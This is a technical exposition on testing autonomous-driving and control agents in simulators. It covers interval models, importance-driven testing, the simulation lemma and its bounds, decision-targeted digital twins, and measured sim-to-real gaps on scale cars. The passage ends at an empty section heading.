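The lower limits add up to 0.92. The worst case assigns 0.03 of the remaining 0.08 to the barrier and 0.05 to drifting, which gives a risk of $0.07 \times 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.037$. Assigning the remainder to the safest state first gives the best-case risk, 0.003.

This simple rule makes interval models practical. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), the journal version of the work by Givan and colleagues, describes them as an efficiently solvable special case of decision processes with imprecise parameters. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses this kind of worst-case choice in every round of its calculation.

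However, the range can be wider than necessary. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a paper on software for these models, treats the intervals as independent of one another. If the tester is unsure how slippery a road is, the adversary can make it slippery in one cell and dry in the next, even though a single friction coefficient may apply to the whole road.

### More runs, same wrong answer

The real pedestrian at the kerb steps out with probability 0.02. The interval from 1,000 simulated seconds is 0.005 to 0.018, which excludes this value. With 100,000 seconds and 1,000 step-outs, the interval would shrink to between 0.0094 and 0.0106. The tester would know the simulator's probability more precisely, but the estimate would be no closer to the real one. A simulation of 100 seconds with one step-out gives an interval that includes 0.02 only because it is so wide, from 0.0003 to 0.054.

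The worst-case calculation does not correct for the simulator's errors. Suppose the tester also simulates 1,000 emergency stops and the car fails 20 times, so the exact interval for $q$ is 0.012 to 0.031. Over ten seconds, the interval model gives a collision probability between 0.06% and 0.56%, but the real probability is 1.0%. The calculation uses the most harmful values in intervals estimated from simulator runs. To include the real probability, the tester would have to widen those intervals using real measurements.

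### Importance-driven testing

The calculation so far assumes that the tester knows which action the policy chooses in every state. Querying the policy in every state can be slow, especially if each query requires a rendered camera image. Pranger and colleagues developed importance-driven testing to reduce the number of queries. The method requires a complete table, a safety requirement, and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

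The program starts with no information about the policy. For each state, it computes an optimistic estimate of the probability of staying safe, which assumes the agent always takes the safest available action, and a pessimistic estimate, which assumes it always takes the most dangerous one. The policy's true probability of staying safe lies between them. If the pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, the state is safe whatever the policy does, and if the optimistic estimate falls short, no choice of actions can meet the requirement from that state.

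The program then ranks the states by how much depends on the agent's decision. With $e(s,a)$ for the highest probability of staying safe after action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big(e(s,a) - e(s,a')\big).$$

On the slippery grid, suppose an agent has a single lava tile nearby, diagonally ahead to its left. If it tries to move forward, it slides into the lava with probability 2/9. It can also stand still indefinitely, which is perfectly safe but won't get it to the goal. The rank of this state is therefore 2/9. In a distant corner where every action is safe, the rank is 0 and the program doesn't need to query the policy.

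Next, the program queries the policy in the highest-ranked states and deletes the actions the policy did not choose there from the table. It then recomputes both estimates in the smaller table and repeats. Deleting actions never raises the optimistic estimate or lowers the pessimistic one. The two are equal once every state has only one action left, but the program can usually stop long before that.

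The 33 queries on the slippery grid took five such cycles. When the program chose states at random instead of by rank, it had to query almost all 196 states. The tested policy had always started from the same place during training. Another policy, trained from random starting places, passed after one cycle in every state where safety was possible.

Pranger and colleagues also tested five policies for steering a drone between buildings, each designed for a different wind strength. The model had 25,517 states, and the drone had to avoid collisions and stay within the boundaries with a probability of at least 95%. The three policies for weaker winds met this requirement from every state where it was possible to do so. The other two, for wind settings of 0.75 and 1.0, failed from 15 and 775 states respectively where a better policy would have met it, even though their designers had aimed for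 safety. The experiment did not test how a policy designed for a light wind would perform in a strong one. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the calculation with the transition probabilities for the strong wind.

The ranking saved time in these tests, which ran on an ordinary computer without parallel processing:

| Environment | States | Time with ranking | Time without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
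| Slippery grid | 196 | 12 s | 26 s |
| Streets of Barcelona | 426 | 25 s | 37 s |
| Drone, weakest wind | 25,517 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| Drone, strongest wind | 25,517 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

In the Barcelona example, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. Its policy made wrong decisions at several crossings. Random testing with 2,000 queries found only about 13 starting states from which it failed.

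For the skiing game with 2.2 million states, the program grouped similar states into clusters and tested a fifth of each. If one test in a cluster failed, it marked the whole cluster as unsafe. With clusters of about 25 states, this required up to five times fewer tests and took 86 minutes instead of 127. However, sampling loses the guarantee, because a dangerous state may be among the untested four-fifths.

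Without clustering, the method proves that the policy is safe under the given model. Pranger and colleagues set the probabilities for the slippery tiles themselves, so their model matches the grid exactly. The kerb model may not match reality. Suppose the probability of a collision within ten seconds must be at most 0.6%. The exact table gives 0.2%, and the worst case of the interval model gives 0.56%, so the car passes under both. Both results follow correctly from their premises, but those premises are wrong, and the real probability is 1.0%, so the car fails the requirement.

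### Statistical model checking

A tester who only wants to evaluate one policy from one starting situation doesn't need a table. Statistical model checking samples complete runs, as described in the first section, checks them against a formal requirement, and reports the result with a confidence level. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. This number is the same for a grid with 196 states and a city simulator with too many states to list.

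The term also covers methods that first build a table from samples, as Kueffner and colleagues do. They explain that testers sample whole runs mainly because the system is too large to compute, even though its probabilities are known, but build a table from samples when the probabilities are unknown and each sample is hard to obtain.

Testing with whole simulator runs also has drawbacks. If the estimate can be off by one percentage point, the tester cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in a million from zero. The tester needs new runs after each policy change and for each different starting situation, whereas the table already includes those situations.

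Even sampling whole runs directly from a digital twin can be impractical. In *Verification of Digital Twins through Statistical Model Checking*, Gunasekaran and Haverkort worked with the twin of a self-driving truck in a distribution centre, built at about one-thirteenth of full size. Its path planner, controller and 3D simulation exchanged messages with no central schedule, and the simulated truck always crashed before reaching its dock. They logged about 50,000 messages in a three-minute run and used them to build a much simpler model of when each program sends and receives, which they could test with UPPAAL SMC, a statistical model checker. This simplification introduces its own errors. In the logs, the programs repeated each exchange roughly ten times before switching to another. The model fixes this number at exactly ten, so it can't be used to check what happens in an unusually long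 exchange.

### What fits in a table

Model checking can handle millions of states when the probabilities are supplied, as the skiing game shows. Estimating them from samples is much harder. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, methods that do so often solve models with tens of thousands of transitions. In their hardest example, a model of a wireless network, the standard method used about 2.5 million samples and only narrowed the probability it was estimating to a range 0.91 wide, out of a possible 1.

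They reduced the number of samples by estimating only what affects the answer. For instance, if every route out of a group of states eventually leads to the goal, the exact probabilities inside the group don't affect the chance of ever reaching the goal. If a state can be reached only by taking one particular action in one other state, the program can estimate the two transitions as a single step. Together with better intervals, these shortcuts achieved the same precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

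These methods can handle a car and one pedestrian on a short stretch of road, but not street traffic. Adding one other car to the detailed kerb scene, with the same cells for its distance and speed, would increase the table from 6,000 to 9 million states. Sampling each action in each state 1,000 times would take about 143 years of simulated driving.

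## How errors in transition probabilities change a test result

At the kerb, the simulator's value of $p$ is too low by 0.01 and its value of $q$ by 0.03. It gives a collision probability of 0.2%, when the real one is 1.0%. The simulation lemma connects local errors like these to the error in a test result. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced it to show that an agent can plan well with a model it has learned if the model is accurate enough.

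### From one step to a whole run

Write $P$ for the real transition probabilities and $\hat P$ for the simulator's, and let $f_n(s)$ and $\hat f_n(s)$ be the corresponding probabilities of failure within $n$ steps from state $s$. The policy is the same in both, so the state determines the action and the notation can omit it. Each failure probability follows the equation from the first section, so for any state that is not already a failure,

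$$f_n(s) - \hat f_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\, f_{n-1}(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\, \hat f_{n-1}(s').$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\, f_{n-1}(s')$ splits the difference into two parts:

$$\sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big] f_{n-1}(s') \;+\; \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s) \big[f_{n-1}(s') - \hat f_{n-1}(s')\big].$$

The first part is the effect of the simulator's error in this step. The second is the difference that remains one step later, averaged over the states that simulated runs reach. We can split that difference in the same way, and continue until no steps remain and both failure probabilities agree. The result is

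$$f_n(s_0) - \hat f_n(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \sum_s \hat d_t(s) \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big] f_{n-t-1}(s'),$$

where $\hat d_t(s)$ is the probability that a simulated run is in the non-failure state $s$ after $t$ steps. This is an exact equation. An error in a transition probability matters more if simulated runs often reach that state, and if the transition leads somewhere dangerous in reality. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course at the University of Washington, gives the same identity for rewards that count for less the later they arrive. Exchanging the roles of simulator and reality gives another exact equation, with real visits and simulated risks.

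A simpler bound follows because the risks $f$ lie between 0 and 1. The innermost sum is largest if failure is certain from every next state whose probability the simulator understates, and impossible from the others. It then equals the difference in the probability of a single event, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, then

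$$|f_n(s_0) - \hat f_n(s_0)| \le n\varepsilon.$$

### How tight the bound is

With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proofs give such values because they add another $\varepsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

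Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, which is the probability that two distributions share. At the kerb, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01 in the simulator and 0.02 in reality, so the distributions share 0.01 for stepping out and 0.98 for staying, or 0.99 in total. In general, a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ leaves an overlap of $1-\varepsilon$. Each step preserves at least that share of the previous overlap, so after $n$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ remains. The failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most

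$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Lobel and Parr prove the corresponding bound for total rewards and construct an example that reaches it exactly. In a similar example for failures, a system never fails in the simulator but fails with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in reality. The probabilities of failure within $n$ steps then differ by exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so no bound based only on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ can be tighter.

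The tighter bound helps a safety test only a little. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound falls only from 0.0100 to 0.00995. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, it falls from 3 to 0.95, which still allows almost any result. To get a more useful bound, the tester needs to know where the errors are.

### The kerb example, solved

In each second of the kerb scene, the pedestrian steps out and the car then fails to stop with probability $pq$. The probability of a collision within ten seconds is therefore

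$$1-(1-pq)^{10}.$$

In the simulator $pq = 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, which gives 0.00200. In reality $pq = 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, which gives 0.00996, almost five times as much. The difference is 0.00796. (If the scene ended as soon as the car had stopped once, the formula would be $q(1-(1-p)^{10})$, and the two results would be 0.0019 and 0.0091.)

To apply the lemma, we divide each second into two steps, one for the pedestrian's decision and one for the car's response, so ten seconds contain 20 steps. The total variation distance is 0.01 at the kerb and 0.03 when the pedestrian is in the road. The simple bound uses the larger distance and gives $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$. Lobel and Parr's method reduces this to $1 - 0.97^{20} = 0.46$.

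These bounds assume that the larger error occurs at every step, but in the simulator the pedestrian is in the road for only one second out of a hundred. Weighting each local error by how often its state occurs in the simulator gives $0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.0103$ per second, or 0.10 over ten seconds. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a similar bound that averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that occur in the simulated model.

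The result is still far too high because it counts every extra step-out as a collision. A pedestrian who steps out has a collision risk of 0.05, so the error at the kerb contributes $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$ per second. The error in the road leads directly to a collision, so it contributes $0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.0003$ per second. The total is 0.0008 per second, or 0.0080 over ten seconds.

| Method | Difference in collision probability |
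|---|---|
| Number of steps times largest local error | at most 0.60 |
| Overlap, after Lobel and Parr | at most 0.46 |
| Local errors weighted by simulated visits | at most 0.10 |
| Simulated visits and real consequences | about 0.0080 |
| Exact calculation | 0.00796 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the hand calculation is based on every run lasting the full ten seconds. Accounting for the runs that end early gives the exact result.

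The two errors multiply each other, so neither has a share of its own. With real visits and simulated risks, the pedestrian contributes $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$ per second and the car contributes $0.02 \times 0.03 = 0.0006$. The total is the same, but the pedestrian's share falls from five-eighths to a quarter. Correcting only $p$ would raise the simulated collision probability from 0.2% to 0.4%, and correcting only $q$ would raise it to 0.5%.

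Because a tester who knew all the real values would not need the simulator, the lemma is more useful for deciding what to measure. The tester can use simulated risks and a record of which states the real agent visits to estimate where an error in the transition probabilities would change the test result most.

### Rare failures depend on relative error

The simulator's $p$ is half the real $p$ and its $q$ is two-fifths of the real $q$, so their product is a fifth of the real product. If a crash required five unlikely events in a row, and a simulator understated the probability of each by 30%, it would understate the probability of the crash by a factor of about six.

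A simulator with small absolute errors can still be too inaccurate for testing rare failures. Suppose the total variation distance between its transition probabilities and the real ones is one in a million in every state. Over 100 steps, the estimated failure probability could be wrong by up to one in ten thousand. If the developer wants to show that fewer than one run in a million fails, that error is 100 times the limit.

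Kearns and Singh's own proof also uses relative error, but only after setting aside every run that includes a very unlikely transition, because such runs contribute little to an agent's average reward. For the remaining runs, they show that if each transition probability is right to within a factor of $1 \pm \Delta$, the probability of a run with $T$ steps is right to within a factor of $(1 \pm \Delta)^T$. Excluding the unlikely runs is sensible when the goal is a high average reward, but in a safety test those runs may include all the crashes.

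Kearns and Singh's proof also requires impractical accuracy. For the previous section's table of 6,000 kerb states, with 100 steps and a permitted error of one percentage point, the proof requires every transition probability to be correct to within about $2 \times 10^{-18}$. Kearns and Singh only needed to show that the required accuracy grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so they had no reason to look for a practical tolerance.

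### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually train a learned simulator to maximise the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to recorded transitions. Using $p = 0.01$ instead of 0.02 lowers this average by only 0.004 per second. If the model also predicts the car's small sideways movements, which follow a normal distribution, and underestimates their standard deviation by 10%, that error lowers the average by 0.012. If training could correct only one of these errors, correcting the sideways movements would raise the average more, although they may have nothing to do with collisions.

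In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn that a model with 99% average accuracy can be wrong about a single crucial transition. An agent trained in the simulator may discover this transition and use it repeatedly, because it earns rewards there that it would not earn in reality. Testing the agent in the same simulator then hides the problem, since the agent has learned to seek out states where the simulated rewards are too high.

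Dann and colleagues propose to train the simulator against the policy whose performance it predicts least accurately. To find such a policy, they reward an agent for reaching states where the simulator's next-state predictions are bad. They report that the method reduced prediction errors in important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in control experiments. However, the search needs real transitions, so it could be done with a laboratory robot but not with a car on a public road.

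Their bound on the simulator's error also depends on how well the training data covers the agent's behaviour. The bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, the largest ratio between how often the agent takes an action in a given state and how often that pair occurs in the data. For example, if hard braking makes up 0.1% of the recorded driving but 5% of the agent's, $\kappa$ is at least 50. If the recordings contain no hard braking, there is no finite $\kappa$ and the bound does not apply.

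### Events with probability zero

Because CARLA deletes pedestrians after a collision, an agent could leave injured people in the path of other traffic every time and still have no secondary impacts in its results. Running more simulations or training another agent to provoke failures would not reveal these impacts, because they have zero probability in the simulator whatever action is taken.

Omitting a one-in-a-million event from a simulator barely changes the total variation distance between the simulator and the real system. The omission makes the average logarithm of the simulator's probabilities minus infinity, because the simulator gives the event a probability of zero, but only if the event occurs in the data used for the comparison.

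Adding a small probability to every transition, as Varetti and colleagues do, lets a test find the event, but the failure probability then depends on a number the developer made up. The method also works only if the simulator's states can represent the event. In CARLA, for example, adding a small probability of a second impact would have no effect until someone programmed injured pedestrians to remain in the road.

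### When the order is enough

Developers often want to know which of two versions of an agent is safer, and a simulator can rank them correctly even if both estimated failure probabilities are wrong. In the kerb example, an error in $p$ alone cannot change the safety ranking of two cars that face the same pedestrians, because the car with the higher $q$ has the higher collision probability for every $p$ above zero.

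An error that affects the two cars differently can reverse the order. Suppose one car drives fast and relies on hard braking, while another slows down early. If the simulated brakes are too good, the first car benefits more:

| | Simulated $q$ | Real $q$ | Simulated collision probability | Real collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that brakes hard | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| Car that slows early | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.25% | 0.60% |

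The simulator ranks the two cars in the wrong order. With the correct $q$ for both cars but the same wrong $p$, it would give 0.50% and 0.30%, which are half the real probabilities but in the right order.

A simulator is certain to rank two agents correctly if the simulated difference between their failure probabilities is greater than the sum of the errors in those probabilities. By the same reasoning, Lobel and Parr show that the true value of the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best policy's true value by at most twice the largest error in any policy's simulated value. The shortfall may be much smaller if the errors are similar for all the policies.

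### Decision-targeted digital twins

In *DT2*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) propose a decision-targeted digital twin (DT²), which is trained to rank policies correctly as well as to predict the next state. Their method starts from a theorem about twins that cannot represent the real system exactly, for example because the neural network is too small. Among such twins, the one with the least one-step prediction error always ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward function.

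In one of their examples, a system has a state $x$, and an action $a$ changes it by $a - a^3$ plus random noise. The twin can only represent a change of $\beta a$, with $\beta$ learned from data. If the recorded actions are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the squared error is smallest at $\beta = -0.35$. The twin then predicts that the action 0.58 lowers $x$by 0.20, but the action actually raises $x$ by 0.38. If the goal is a high $x$, the twin ranks the three policies that always choose −0.58, 0 or 0.58 in exactly the wrong order. This happens because large actions affect the fit most, and for those the negative sign is correct. DT² learned a positive slope instead, which fits the recordings worse but ranks the three policies correctly.

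The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It shows that an imperfect twin can put options in the wrong order for some goal, but not that this is likely for the developer's goal. The proof starts with an event whose probability is wrong in the twin, such as 0.02 when the real probability is 0.05. The agent must then choose between a reward of 1 if the event occurs and a certain reward of 0.03. The first option has the higher expected reward in reality, but the second has the higher expected reward in the twin. Because the certain reward is set after the error is found, the same construction works against any imperfect twin, including one trained with DT².

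To train for the order, DT² compares policies in pairs. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, where a policy's value is its expected total reward, and let $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ be the twin's estimate of it. For a set $C$ of pairs, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(i,j) \in C} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right) \tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right).$$

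The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the product is close to 1 if both differences are large and have the same sign, and close to −1 if they are large and have opposite signs. Pairs with nearly equal values have little effect. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how large a difference must be to have much effect. The full training loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{sim}} + \lambda L_{\text{rank}}$, where $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the main experiments.

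The real values are usually unknown, so Amad and van der Schaar estimate them with fitted Q-evaluation. This method trains a network to predict the future reward of each action in each state. For every recorded transition, the prediction should equal the reward received plus the predicted future reward from the next state, discounted for the delay. The method estimates each policy's value without simulating any runs.

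They tested DT² on six control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot run, with five kinds of neural network. Each task had six policies to rank. One measure was regret, the difference in real value between the best policy and the one the twin selected. Another was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely. (Researchers also use rank correlations to compare simulated and real tests of robots.)

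| Average over tasks and networks | Usual training | DT² |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Squared prediction error | 1.21 | 1.41 |

DT² reduced regret by 54% but increased squared error by 17%. The reduction in regret varied between tasks. With the best network for each method, regret fell from 7.10 to 1.64 on the four-legged robot, but the two methods were practically equal on a one-legged hopping robot.

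These experiments used another simulator in place of the real system. Amad and van der Schaar ran all six policies in it to collect the training data, so the data covered the states that mattered for the comparison. A developer who had already run every candidate on the real system could rank them at least roughly from the recorded rewards, without a twin. Fitted Q-evaluation alone also ranked the policies well, and on the four-legged robot it did better than DT², with zero regret. The twin's advantage is that people can inspect its simulated runs.

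A test on new policies is closer to what a developer needs. In a simulated cancer treatment, Amad and van der Schaar used the twin to rank 11 policies that were not used in its training. Regret fell from 96 to 49 and the rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.50, so the ranking improved but was still unreliable. They acknowledge that if the data cover the candidate policies poorly, the value estimates can be biased and the twin can learn the same bias.

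The method would also need adjustment for rare failures. If a policy's value were its probability of avoiding a collision, the two real cars in the table above would differ in value by 0.004. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in the main experiments, this pair would have almost no effect on training. A much smaller $\alpha$ would give the pair more weight but also make training more sensitive to errors in the estimated values. Even a perfect ranking cannot show that the best car is safe enough to release.

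### Right transitions, wrong action

The derivation of the simulation lemma assumed that the policy takes the same action in the same state in both the simulator and reality. This fails if the policy acts on camera images and the simulated images differ from the real ones. Let $O(o|s)$ be the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a|o)$ the probability that the policy then takes action $a$. The probability of the next state is

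$$P^\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a P(s'|s,a) \sum_o O(o|s)\, \pi(a|o).$$

Even if every $P(s'|s,a)$ is correct, an error in $O$ changes how often the policy takes each action, and so changes the test result. The lemma still holds if we apply it to $P^\pi$, which includes the effects of the sensors.

Suppose the simulated brakes and tyres match the real ones exactly. The car hits the pedestrian in 1% of cases if it detects them in time, and always if it detects them late. Detection is late in 1% of cases with the simulated camera, and in 4% with the real camera, which has glare and a dirty lens. Then $q$ is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.02, in the simulator, and $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.01$, or about 0.05, in reality. These are the two values in the kerb example, so the camera alone could explain the whole error in $q$.

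Da and colleagues list sensor noise and resolution among the causes of differences between simulated and real images. The size of a difference is a poor predictor of its effect. A simulated sky in a slightly wrong shade of blue changes thousands of pixels but probably none of the car's actions, while a small loss of contrast around a pedestrian can delay braking by half a second.

This error appears only when the policy drives each car using that car's own sensor readings. If a tester instead sent the same recorded brake commands to the real car and the simulated one, both would stop in the same distance, because the commands bypass the camera.

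## How large the measured gap is in driving and robotics

To measure the reality gap, a tester needs to run the same agent through the same scenario in reality and in simulation. The tester can then compare single transitions, whole trajectories or verdicts (whether the agent passed the test) between the matched runs. At ten steps per second, one minute of driving gives 600 transitions but only one trajectory and one verdict. Transitions are therefore the most plentiful data, but they are the least direct evidence about the verdict, which is what the tester wants to know.

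### Telling real transitions from simulated ones

An engineer rarely knows the real probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ and has only recorded examples. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, can still estimate how the two sets of probabilities differ. The engineer mixes equal numbers of real and simulated transitions and trains a neural network to estimate the probability $D$ that a given transition is real. If each state and action occurs equally often in both sets, the correct value is

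$$D = \frac{P}{P+\hat P}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P}{\hat P} = \frac{D}{1-D},$$

where $P$ is the real probability of the transition and $\hat P$ the simulated one.

For example, when the pedestrian is in the road, the car fails to stop with probability 0.05 in reality and 0.02 in the simulator. Of the failed stops in the mixed data, 0.05/0.07, or 71%, are real. A well-trained classifier outputs this value as $D$, so $D/(1-D)$ gives the correct ratio of real to simulated failure probability, 2.5.

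The classifier's accuracy is much less informative. The classifier does best by labeling every failed stop "real" and every successful one "simulated". This is correct for 5% of the real cases and 98% of the simulated ones, or 51.5% overall, which is only slightly better than chance. In general, the best possible accuracy is $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance. A developer could truthfully report that a classifier can barely tell the simulator from reality, even though the simulator understates the rate of dangerous failed stops by a factor of 2.5.

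States and actions seldom occur equally often in both sets. If the real car spent more time in heavy traffic, the network might classify transitions as real based on the traffic alone. The usual correction is to train another classifier on only the state and action, then divide the odds $D/(1-D)$ from the full classifier by the odds from this one. The resulting ratio measures the part of the difference that comes from the next state.

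The method needs enough real examples of the transition in question. Even with unlimited simulated stops, a tester would need a few hundred real emergency stops to have a good chance of detecting that the failure rate is 5% rather than 2%. The ratio also doesn't measure how much an error would change the test result.

### In-the-loop set-ups

Testers can also replace parts of a simulation with real equipment, which helps them find where the gap arises. In a model-in-the-loop test, both the driving logic and the surroundings are computational models. A software-in-the-loop test runs the actual driving software in a simulated world. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical component, such as the car's control computer, receives simulated inputs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a whole physical vehicle moves in real space while its software receives data from a virtual scene. Mixed reality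 adds virtual objects to what real sensors detect.

Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their review that these labels do not fully specify which parts of a test are real. Some researchers use "hardware-in-the-loop" for an ordinary drive in a real car on a track.

One experiment ran the same driving software in four of these set-ups. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small electric car with a camera and a lidar sensor, and a simulated copy of the car and its track:

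| Set-up | Vehicle | Sensor data | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with virtual objects added | simulated |
| Real test | real | real | real |

For the two middle set-ups, infrared cameras located the car 100 times a second, and the simulator moved its copy of the car to the same place. In mixed reality, the simulator drew only the obstacles, and a program laid them over the real camera image. For lidar, the program kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each point.

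The driving software always ran on the same workstation, including in the real tests. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded the difference in computing delay between a workstation and a car's own processor, which is part of the gap.

### Same commands, different paths

The simplest way to test a vehicle model is to send identical commands to the real and the simulated car. With the same throttle for three seconds, the small car covered 2.87 metres on average, and its simulated copy covered 0.87 metres more. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated radius was 0.81 metres too small. In right turns, the error was only 0.16 metres. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suspect that the copy was calibrated on right turns and therefore does not reproduce an asymmetry in the real car's steering.

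Almost all of these errors disappeared in the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, which is unsurprising because that set-up uses the real vehicle. The result confirms that the tracking and the commands worked, but it is not evidence of a better model of the car.

Replaying commands overstates the gap in normal driving, where a driver corrects errors. When the same control program steered both cars towards fixed points, the simulated path differed from the real one by 7 cm on a straight and 38 cm in sharp turns. Feedback can also increase an error, because a car that enters a bend slightly too wide sees a different image and may then steer further off course.

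These path differences are Fréchet distances. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For paths $A$ and $B$,

$$F(A,B) = \min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{0\le t\le 1}\ \big|A(\alpha(t)) - B(\beta(t))\big|,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two walkers' schedules. The measure respects the order of the points but ignores timing. Two cars that follow the same line have a distance of zero even if one is a second later, and at the kerb that second could decide whether there is a collision.

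Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin on an 11-metre indoor track. Three kinds of neural network drove 50 laps each in simulation and in reality. The study compared distributions, which ignore the order of the measurements. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but those of the car's position in the lane differed, and the real car made more frequent and sharper corrections.

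Both findings can be true because a distribution of steering angles does not show when the car used each one. A car that steers left and then right ends up in a different place from one that steers right and then left, even though both use the same angles. Stocco and colleagues note that if they had looked only at the steering, they would have concluded that behaviour transfers well.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The real car could not measure its own position, so another neural network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. More importantly, different networks drove the simulated and real cars, one trained on simulated images and the other on real images. They shared an architecture but were different policies, so the runs were not strictly matched, and some of the difference may come from training instead of from the simulator.

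The largest claims about trajectories come from companies. Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, announced in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on comparing how its lorries drove in real tests and in digital twins of those tests. This is the right kind of comparison, but Waabi made the measurement itself, and the meaning of the percentage depends on how the error was calculated. If the remaining 0.3% were the position error as a share of the distance driven, the simulated lorry would be 3 metres off after a kilometre. If it were the share of runs in which the simulation and the real test gave different verdicts, three runs in a thousand would mislead the tester. In either case, the figure would not show how well the simulator reproduces situations outside the paired drives.

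### Re-running simulated failures on a track

An agent tested in simulation and in the real world can pass both tests, fail both, pass only in simulation (false confidence) or fail only in simulation (a false alarm). A tester needs all four counts because an agreement rate does not show which error is more common.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and real tests of a full-size autonomous car. They formally described each scenario and its safety requirement, used a program to generate test cases and run them in simulation, and then repeated selected cases with the real car at an industrial test facility. They conclude that simulation can identify test cases worth running on a track, and that testers can use this method to evaluate the gap between simulation and reality systematically.

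Repeating simulated failures on the track shows how many were false alarms. Even if all of them recurred, the simulator might still be missing most real failures, because the cases that passed in simulation were not repeated on the track. To estimate false confidence, the tester has to run some of those passing cases on the track.

Small cars make it practical to run many physical tests. Stocco and colleagues disturbed the camera images in 19 ways, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at five levels of severity. Each of the three networks drove one lap under all 95 conditions, both in simulation and in the physical world. The researchers also tried adversarial examples, which are images with slight changes computed to mislead the network. The tests took 642 laps in total.

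Each lap received a severity score based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early this happened. The real and simulated cars had the same score in 165 (58%) of the 285 comparisons with disturbed images. The real car did worse in 76 comparisons and the simulated car in 44.

The 58% figure is strict because it counts two cars that left the track at different bends as a mismatch. The reported counts of passes and failures imply that the pass-or-fail result matched between the two worlds in about 85% of cases. However, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Most of the disturbances were severe, so about 70% of laps failed in each world, and two unrelated tests with those failure rates would agree 59% of the time.

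When images were disturbed, failures in this simulator predicted real failures fairly reliably, but passes did not reliably predict real passes. The real car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 conditions that the simulated car passed, whereas only about 18 of roughly 200 simulated failures (about 9%) did not recur on the real car.

The pattern reversed with adversarial examples. The score was the same in 20 of 36 comparisons and worse in simulation in the other 16. One network failed 8 of 12 simulated laps but none of the real ones. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to the natural noise in real images, which disrupts the attack's computed changes. The simulator therefore understated the effect of blur and overstated the effect of attacks, so no single correction factor would have fixed both errors.

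They also looked for a way to tell which simulated passes were unreliable. They measured how much the simulated car's steering predictions varied as it drove when they randomly switched off parts of the network. If they had repeated only the 42 most variable passes on the real car, they would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures and saved about 13 hours. They describe this as 5% missed failures, but the 4 missed failures are 5% of all 86 conditions and 16% of the hidden failures.

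### The same software in four set-ups

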